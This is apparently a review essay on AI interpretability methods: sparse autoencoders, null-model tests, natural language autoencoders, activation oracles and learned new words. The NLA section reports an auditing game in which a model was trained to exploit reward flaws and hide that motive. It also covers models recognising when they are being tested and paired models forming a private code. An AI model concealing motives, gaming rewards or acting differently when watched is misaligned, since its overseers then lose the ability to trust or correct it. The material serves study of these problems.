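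Individual unstable features rarely reappear, but the subspace they span together does. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat field using different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. When 20 of the features lay in a single plane, SAEs found the plane but not the individual features, which reappeared only about 25% of the time. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. In GPT-2, the subspace's effective dimension is roughly 60% of that of the whole space, so finding it narrows the search only moderately.

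If this explanation is right, the label on an unstable feature may accurately describe when that feature fires but still reflect an arbitrary choice of axes. Researchers would need to interpret the whole subspace, and a short English label is poorly suited to that.

Stability also depends on the SAE's design. An older type had almost no unstable features, but it reproduced the activations less accurately. Stability alone therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own units.

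### How the decoder's training text affects its features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2, a small Google model, the SAEs trained on less text reproduced the activations nearly as well as the reference did. However, only 2.2% of features in the 5-million-token SAE closely matched a reference feature. The share rose to 16.9% at 25 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million.

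Looser matches could be misleading. For example, the closest match for a feature labelled as about cancer, disease and medical research was a reference feature for mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, the features' directions agreed closely and their labels were nearly the same, both describing comparatives such as those followed by "than".

When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations for variety instead of at random, the labels predicted new firings better in 79% of comparisons, but the SAEs generally reproduced the activations less well. Selecting for variety favoured unusually large activations, so the features became easier to describe partly because the sample no longer resembled ordinary text.

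A defender of the closed-system view might want to avoid outside text altogether. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried this by giving a model only the marker that begins a text, letting it write about 100 million tokens, and training SAEs on the result. They measured the share of features that two SAEs with different seeds had in common. For Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29% with the model's own text, 22% with two collections of instructions and answers, and 13% with a third. Pythia had not been trained on such instructions, so the shares may be lower because those collections fit its training distribution poorly.

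The model's own text did no better than ordinary web text, though. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share was 18% with the model's own text and 22% with either of two web collections. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what such models have learned. Their comparisons used only two seeds, so the small differences mean little. Still, the result counts against the idea that training an SAE only on a model's own text is enough to find the model's real features.

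### Good scores for random networks

To test labels on a large scale, researchers have one language model describe a feature and another use the description to predict when the feature will fire on new text. The score for these predictions is quite repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one SAE with different seeds and got an average score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

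Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and found that the SAEs' features could still get high scores. They also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues with a similar result. Even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a feature may fire on a particular word, and a label naming that word will predict when it fires. The label describes the input accurately but reveals nothing that the model has learned. In this case, stability was a better guide to whether features reflected learning, because the share of stable features fell sharply when the weights were random.

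Other tests can give a less trained SAE a higher score. Chanin audited six tests from SAEBench, a standard collection. Two of them remove features and measure whether this affects only the intended concept. With 500 features removed, scores on both fell as the SAE trained. With ten removed, scores on one test still fell for two of the four SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 points per billion training tokens. In another experiment, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished four similar SAEs.

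### Comparing a model with random versions of itself

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar warning. It recommends testing every explanation against a null model, which is a version of the network that lacks whatever the explanation describes. The simplest null model has the same architecture but random weights.

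The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the real one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes that used BERT's internal states to tell whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, passed the test only at the middle layers.

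In a third experiment, researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of a small Pythia model. The vectors for the place names, before any layer processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the model. Training the layers therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

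A failed test does not show that the information is missing, since much of it may come from the words themselves and survive the random layers. Passing is weak evidence for a label, because it shows only that training made a difference. The song-title unit could pass easily even though "song title" and "song title or chemical name" fit its firings equally well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem and calls it non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In such cases, it recommends that researchers report all of those explanations instead of picking one. For the song-title unit, they would publish a list of possible labels, which reflects the evidence accurately but is less useful to someone who wants to know what the unit stands for.

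### Changing a feature to test its label

Causal tests can rule out some of the possible labels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* what different tests can establish, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a feature tends to fire before refusals, researchers can use it to predict them. If strengthening the feature produces more refusals, researchers know that the feature affects refusals on the prompts they tried. Neither result shows that the feature is the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the effect will hold when someone finds a new way to trick the model. A label that predicts when a feature fires on new text has only the first, correlational kind of support.

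Evidence can distinguish two concepts only if they vary independently. Suppose every restaurant review in a collection is happy and every airline review is angry. A feature that fires on the restaurant reviews could stand for food or for happiness, and more reviews of the same kinds won't show which. Joshi and colleagues conclude that what an interpreter can discover depends on which variations are available.

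Some interventions are more informative than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input, so a researcher might conclude that the unit is irrelevant. Setting it to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the unit can affect the output. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal such duplicates.

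Causal results can themselves fail to carry over to new data, as an experiment with very small models showed.

### Predicting what a model will do with unfamiliar input

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training examples. The first required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also required them to nest properly. The rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which the models never saw in training. Every model learned the training task almost perfectly, but on the new strings some followed the first rule, others followed the second, and a small group judged a string only by its first bracket.

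The researchers tried to predict these differences from the models' attention heads, using only strings like those in training. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from positions where they had not. Models with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers found a similar link in 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

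The individual heads were less reliable than the prediction. Only 77% of the heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings also tracked it on new ones. One common type hindered the nesting rule. Models with those heads followed the rule more closely once the researchers disabled the attention patterns. An interpreter who labelled such a head "applies the nesting rule" would have predicted the model's answers correctly for the wrong reason.

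Disabling the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A causal test on familiar text may therefore be a poor guide to what a feature does elsewhere. Predicting behaviour on new input is a more demanding test, but Li and colleagues had hundreds of tiny models and knew the possible rules in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the rules a large language model might be following.

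### Starting from behaviour in its setting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers should observe what a model does in many settings before studying its internal states. They call such observation ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. They borrow an example from neuroscience, that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. People first saw birds fly and could then ask what feathers contributed.

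The main examples concern beliefs. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be detecting what experts widely believe, since the true sentences in the labelled examples are mostly ones that experts believe. Even if the probe detects what the model treats as true, the model might only be accepting a claim for some purpose, as a lawyer may accept a client's story during a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers would have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

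Friedman and Duede think the relevant setting for a language model is a conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the earlier conversation, and the tools available, such as a search engine or email. This would expose many labels that hold only for isolated sentences. But behaviour also has more than one possible explanation, and a model may act differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Friedman and Duede still see a place for internal methods. The bracket experiment suggests why, since the models' attention patterns on familiar strings gave information that their nearly identical answers did not.

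### Whether these tests reach the world

A researcher can run many of these tests without leaving the closed system. Tests that use random networks or change activations need only the model and some text. New prompts and the replies in a conversation are also text. Tools bring in new information, but it reaches a text-only model as tokens, which would have the same effect if the search results were made up.

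The tests do rely on facts about the world, though less obviously, because someone has to sort the examples. A researcher must know which strings are song titles before she can say that a unit fires on 80% of them. Suppose she invents plausible titles that no song has, and the unit fires on them just as often. "Phrase that looks like a song title" then seems a better label than "song title", but she can conclude this only because she knows that no songs have the invented titles.

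If the unit fired more often on the real titles, it might be tracking songs, or only phrases that were common in the training data. Songs released after training could help separate these possibilities, since their titles would be unfamiliar to the model. The model would need a search tool to tell them from the titles the researcher had invented. If it found the new songs in an online catalogue, the unit might then fire on exactly the titles listed there. The researcher would still have to check that the catalogue was accurate before she could say that the unit had picked out the real songs.

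## Whether a model's states can be translated into English without an outside check

Feature labels may fail on new examples. A newer method instead has a language model write a description of each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). They call the method unsupervised because nobody has to supply the correct descriptions. If it needed no outside check at all, it would strongly support the closed-system view's method claim, that an interpreter needs only the weights and the text.

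### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study, the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. A round trip works like this:

1. Run the target model on a text, take the activation h from one layer and one position, and scale it to length 1.
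2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt, where the vector for a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbaliser writes a text z made up of four or five short passages.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which sees neither h nor the original text. It computes a vector AR(z).
4. Measure the squared distance between h and AR(z).

Training reduces the average of this distance over many activations, which is the loss:

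L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by adjusting its output towards h. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes the descriptions that led to small distances more probable. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

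Training went badly when it started from plain copies of the target model, because the verbaliser had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added an earlier training stage. They cut texts off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The main stage doesn't use these summaries, but it includes a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's word probabilities move away from those it had after the first stage, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

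The loss alone would not keep the text readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that "nothing in this objective" requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation's content. In some early runs without the first stage, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. The NLA's way of describing activations in English therefore starts from summaries that Claude wrote from the source texts, without seeing any activations, so an outside interpreter has contributed before the first round trip begins.

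### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

The first stage typically produced an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the main stage raised it to 0.6–0.8. Some of the rise may come from a better reconstructor, but the descriptions also became more useful for predicting facts about the text and the target model's behaviour. Most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

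Editing a description is a stronger test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

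The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because the edited words don't name a number. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation.

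NLAs have also led researchers to previously unknown causes of a model's behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the verbaliser's text mentioned Russian at a point in the prompt before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, which they later confirmed by finding examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with an answer in the original language.

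Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, also reports results from an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors then tried to discover this motive. Without access to the training data, they succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The text used to train the NLA did not mention the supposed flaws, but the NLA's two models started as copies of the altered model, which had already learned about the flaws from made-up documents. When auditors could search the collection that held those documents, an NLA gave them no further advantage.

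### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the target model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they were about general themes rather than details, or if they were repeated at several positions in a text. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other methods.

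The error rate can be very high. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. A judge model compared each claim with the source text and found that 76–93% of the claims were either unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the source text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A claim that goes beyond the source text can still be right about the activation, for example if it concerns what the model is about to write, but an invented name is hard to defend this way.

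Even so, the descriptions were useful enough for a model that read nothing else to pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for Claude models, so the increase may not be general. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

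Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true and informative description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly rules out north and south. East and west remain, and their average is zero, so the reconstructor can do no better than it could without the description. In general, the lowest possible loss after a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

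where μ(z) is the average of the activations that the description leaves open. Lek and colleagues therefore designed Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, knowing that the answer is east or west now helps. Flow-NLA's descriptions remained about as useful, and unsupported claims increased less during training. But it still rewards a description for helping to predict the activation, whether or not its claims are true.

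In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model for the last 50 training steps to reward claims it could verify and penalise those it could show to be false. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when they used the judge throughout training. The judge is an outside check, but it covers only claims that can be compared with the text.

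Bazzani and Mossing also found that an NLA could reveal information that the target model failed to report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to work out a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or a student's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Longer training made the NLA worse at some of their tests, including the one on historical periods. Reconstruction kept improving during that training, so the researchers needed the correct answers to notice the decline.

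### High scores with false descriptions

To test how far an NLA depends on the summaries in its first training stage, Zhang and Turner replaced them with implausible statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The main training stage had brought reconstruction almost to the normal level without teaching the NLA to make plausible statements. Someone judging the two NLAs by their FVE would have thought them about equally good.

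Denamganaï proves that no score of this kind can guarantee that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean. Let AV(h) be the verbaliser's text for h, and let σ be a permutation of all possible texts. It might swap "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Apply σ to everything the verbaliser writes, and have the reconstructor undo σ before it reads the text. Then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h)),

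so every reconstruction is the same as before, although an English reader would now find different claims in the descriptions. This is the permutation argument applied to the translator's own words. The first training stage and the penalty make ordinary English more likely, but Zhang and Turner's result suggests that they can also preserve false statements.

The proof leaves open how much the score depends on individual claims in practice. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The method was to replace one claim c with a false alternative and measure the drop in the reconstruction score r:

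drop = r(z) − r(z with c changed).

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original descriptions scored 0.84, and changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the score, but hiding their content words lowered it drastically. The score therefore depended mostly on the general subject, and Dingeto also found that most of the specific facts were missing from the activation.

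A different problem appeared in toy models trained on stories and marketplace scenes that Dingeto generated from templates, so the true content of each text was known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Similarly, two people who had agreed to say "lamp" for "key" could understand each other while misleading everyone else.

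Dingeto tested this with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions during training. Changing the false wording lowered the score in 53–89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8–23% with the independent one. True claims still affected the independent reconstructor's score, and they should have mattered less too if it had simply been worse. The false wording was therefore a private code between the two models.

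Private codes seem to be less of a problem in released NLAs. Denamganaï gave descriptions from an NLA for a Qwen model to a reconstructor trained for a Gemma model, and it did no worse than the verbaliser's own partner. In the opposite direction, Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage in some tests. But even without a code, the descriptions were a poor guide to details. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each conversation and up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims, then asked a judge model to pick the true one. The result is the share of the possible improvement over a baseline in which the judge reads evidence from the wrong conversation:

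gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The gain was 92–100% when the judge read the conversation, but 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the NLA's description. Identifying which conversation a description came from was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. An NLA description can therefore help identify the right conversation but be of little help in deciding what is true of it.

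### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw a similar distinction for claims about what an activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part might be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not change the score. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick a suspect out of a line-up without establishing what the suspect did.

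Researchers can test whether an internal feature plays a part in working out a model's answer by changing that feature. In one study, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced a feature labelled "Texas" with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The replacement probably wouldn't have had this effect if the feature had played no part in working out the answer.

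A defender of NLAs could point out that the rabbit-to-mouse edit was an intervention too. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that only the model's new rhyme showed what that activation did. They are right that the reconstruction score could not have shown this. Still, the NLA makes such tests much easier to run, because it converts an edited English sentence directly into an activation that can be tested in the model.

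The defender could also cite a finding that deleting true claims from a description harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But all those claims were about the text, not what the model was doing with it. False claims on the right subject also mattered more than unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this pattern if the score measures closeness to the activation, since true claims are usually the closest. Dingeto's audit fits their reading, because changing a specific fact rarely mattered when the subject stayed the same.

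The distinction matters most for claims that a model knows it is being tested. According to Anthropic, NLA descriptions indicated this awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also rose when researchers strengthened an internal direction associated with being tested, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. These results are good evidence that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that represented only the artificial style of test prompts would probably behave the same way, so the results do not show that the model believes it is being tested.

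In Denamganaï's other experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and then without it, so the researcher could check whether the hint had caused the first answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing, whose NLAs also stopped improving early on a similar test, suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind. The probe's success suggests that the activations in Denamganaï's models, at least, contained some of this information and the verbaliser left it out.

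Šekrst and Geld want researchers to test a sample of claims about a state's role by intervention, mark untested claims as hypotheses, publish the error rate for checkable claims, and require stronger evidence when a mistake would be serious. These checks are independent of the NLA, but most don't require leaving the closed system, so the objection is compatible with the method claim. It refutes only the idea that a successful round trip shows the translation is correct. But when the edited model writes "mouse", the experiment has linked an activation to an English word, and the researcher relies on their own knowledge of what mice are.

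### What activation oracles take from outside

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations, such as whether the text that produced them is positive. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to the target model, and some were yes-or-no questions about texts with known labels. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activation, and any text can supply the answers to these.

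The oracles could also answer questions unlike those in their training. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internal states. In another, researchers trained models on facts about fictional people, then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. The prompt did not contain these facts, so the oracles must have used information the target models had learned.

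Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words and found them right 17–65% of the time. Asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful signal. The oracle gave one right and one wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue", and reported 100% confidence in both.

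Other ways of measuring confidence worked better. One was to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appeared. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune this method. Having the oracle score each of 20 candidate words worked even better and also made its answers more accurate, but someone had to supply the list.

The question also gives an oracle outside information. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" because it sounds plausible. An NLA gets no question, so its unprompted mention of Russian was better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. However, an oracle can be unreliable even without a specific question. Denamganaï gave one the general request "Describe this text" and found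 a gain of 19% in the test with true and false accounts, no better than the NLA for the same model. The oracle had not been designed for such a request, so it might do better with specific questions.

| Method | Outside information used in training | How researchers can find errors |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | Claude's summaries of the source texts | Compare claims with the text, or change the activation |
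| NLA with a truth reward | The summaries and a judge model's verdicts | The same checks |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers | Use secrets that researchers planted, or labelled examples |

The secret-word tests work because researchers chose the words and trained the target models to hide them. An auditor who suspects a deployed model of hiding something usually has no known answer to compare with the oracle's, and may not know which possibilities to list. If an NLA describes a hidden motive, the auditor can change the activation and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. But a different motive could produce the same change. For example, a model might flatter a user either to please them or to get a better score.

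## Whether human concepts and model concepts can be matched at all

A language model's internal states could be about the world and still divide it differently from the way people do. Some activations might then have no correct English description, though tests of NLAs and activation oracles assume that one exists. For example, if raters rewarded flattering replies and some merely tactful ones, a model might develop a state that is active for both. "Flattery" would be too narrow a label for that state and "politeness" too broad, and English may have no word for exactly the replies it groups together.

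### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They expect even seemingly shared concepts to differ on closer inspection. If so, relying on existing words can lead people to misinterpret machines and machines to misinterpret people.

Matching can go from the model's concepts to human ones, as when the neuron that tracked whether an Amazon review was positive became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name may lead people to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment, and researchers already tend to see human-like things in networks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the model's concept its own name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that nobody has yet worked out how it differs from the human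 one.

The other direction is from people to the model. The researchers asked Google's Gemma model to "ensure" that its answers were 400–600 or 600–1,000 words long, but none were. They then replaced "ensure" with a new word and trained only that word's vector on answers of the right length. Many more answers then met the limits. Since the rest of the model had not changed, Gemma must already have been able to write longer answers, even though the English request had not produced them. This may show only that Gemma followed such instructions badly, not that it had a different concept of length.

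In a third experiment, the researchers tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the ones it scored highest. When they asked for "extremely" good answers, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. Answers to the opposite request averaged 3.2. In response to one such opposite request, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, which is consistent with the low scores it often gave to refusals.

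Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap between human and model concepts. Their example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players found the move very surprising, and AlphaGo may have chosen it because of a general pattern that people had not noticed. Some people instead expect the gap to disappear as models improve, but the evidence that models converge with one another is mixed.

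Another objection is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. The paper largely accepts this, but argues that a paragraph is hard to reuse or to combine with other words the way English speakers combine "house" with "boat". This makes its conclusion weaker than its title, because if a long description is enough, people can understand the concept in their existing vocabulary, and the new word is a convenient abbreviation.

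### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed the idea into a method with a test of its own. It works like this:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, and start it off with the vector of an unrelated word.
2. Take a set of questions and add a request for an answer of the kind the new word names. Pair each question with one answer that shows the intended concept and one that does not.
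3. Adjust the new word's vector to make the first kind of answer more probable, leaving every other parameter fixed.
4. Ask the model for synonyms of the word, or for a description of the answers it calls for.
5. Put the synonym or description in the word's place and see whether the model's answers still show the concept.

The last step is called plug-in evaluation. The researchers tried it on a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. For the longer descriptions, they put twelve questions about each new word to Gemma, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a single instruction. They then measured how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples each wording closed:

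share of gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score).

| Concept | New word | English description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
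| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions of the new words worked nearly as well as the words themselves, even though nobody had trained Gemma on the descriptions. The clearest failure was the word for answers full of "like", whose description closed only 32% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini had simply noticed how often Gemma's replies used "like".

A good score also doesn't show that a description is accurate, because plug-in evaluation measures whether the description has the intended effect, and many different descriptions could have that effect. Gemini's summary for the wrong-answer word included instructions to produce random characters and avoid complete sentences. Those instructions would lead to wrong answers whatever the new word meant to Gemma.

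In an early experiment, Gemma gave an odd synonym, "lack", for a word trained on single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The phrase also shortened Gemini's answers. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on the work, says "lack" reproduced the terse tone of the trained word better than a plain request for a single sentence did.

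"Lack" may be less alien than it looks, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. Other synonyms probably came from the starting vectors. The words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both started from the vector for "single". Gemma gave "unique" as a synonym for the first and "solitary" for the second, but neither worked well.

The main limitation is that people already had all seven concepts and could state them in English, so the experiment shows that a model can sometimes turn examples into a description when a good description exists. A further test came closer to a machine's concept by training a new word on answers that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with examples in the prompt instead. This showed that the word could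 control the answers, but not that anyone could explain what those answers had in common.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and one for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69.2%. The hope of combining new words is one of the main reasons for inventing them, but when both were used in one request, the figures fell to 84.5% and 23.4%. Ordinary English instructions closed 94.8% and 85.7%, though they had an advantage because the same instructions had produced the training examples.

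When the researchers asked Mistral about the new word for children's answers, it sometimes made up other words, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect these were failed attempts at the new word, which Mistral had never had to produce in training. The researchers acknowledge in their blog post that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

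### When a translation is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be certain that a concept can be translated into another agent's terms, even if it doesn't know those terms. A latent is a hidden variable that an agent uses to explain what it observes.

Two models can make the same predictions with different hidden variables. Suppose Alice and Bob each model 2,000 tosses of one coin, which is equally likely to be a kind that lands heads 90% of the time or a kind that lands tails 90% of the time. The hidden variable in Alice's model is the kind of coin. In Bob's, it is which of ten equally likely machines made the coin, where five machines make each kind. Alice's model gives every possible sequence of tosses the same probability as Bob's does, so no sequence could be evidence for one model over the other.

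Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches, and Λ a hidden variable. Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The kind of coin meets the first condition exactly. It meets the second almost exactly, because a batch of 1,000 tosses leaves practically no doubt about which kind of coin it is. The machine that made the coin meets only the first, because no number of tosses could distinguish two machines that make the same kind of coin.

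The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each of their hidden variables meets the mediation condition. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. In the example, anyone who knows the machine also knows the kind of coin.

The argument that a natural latent is enough starts by fixing Bob's variable at one value, such as machine 7. The two batches are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are always equal, since both give Alice's variable, and Bob must agree that they are equal because he makes the same predictions as Alice. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's variable goes with a single value of Alice's.

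The redundancy condition is necessary because Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's, whichever allowed variable he chooses. Bob may use the first batch itself as his hidden variable, since someone who already knows the first batch learns nothing more about it from the second. Alice must then be able to work out her variable from the first batch alone. Bob could also choose the second batch, so she must be able to work it out from that alone too.

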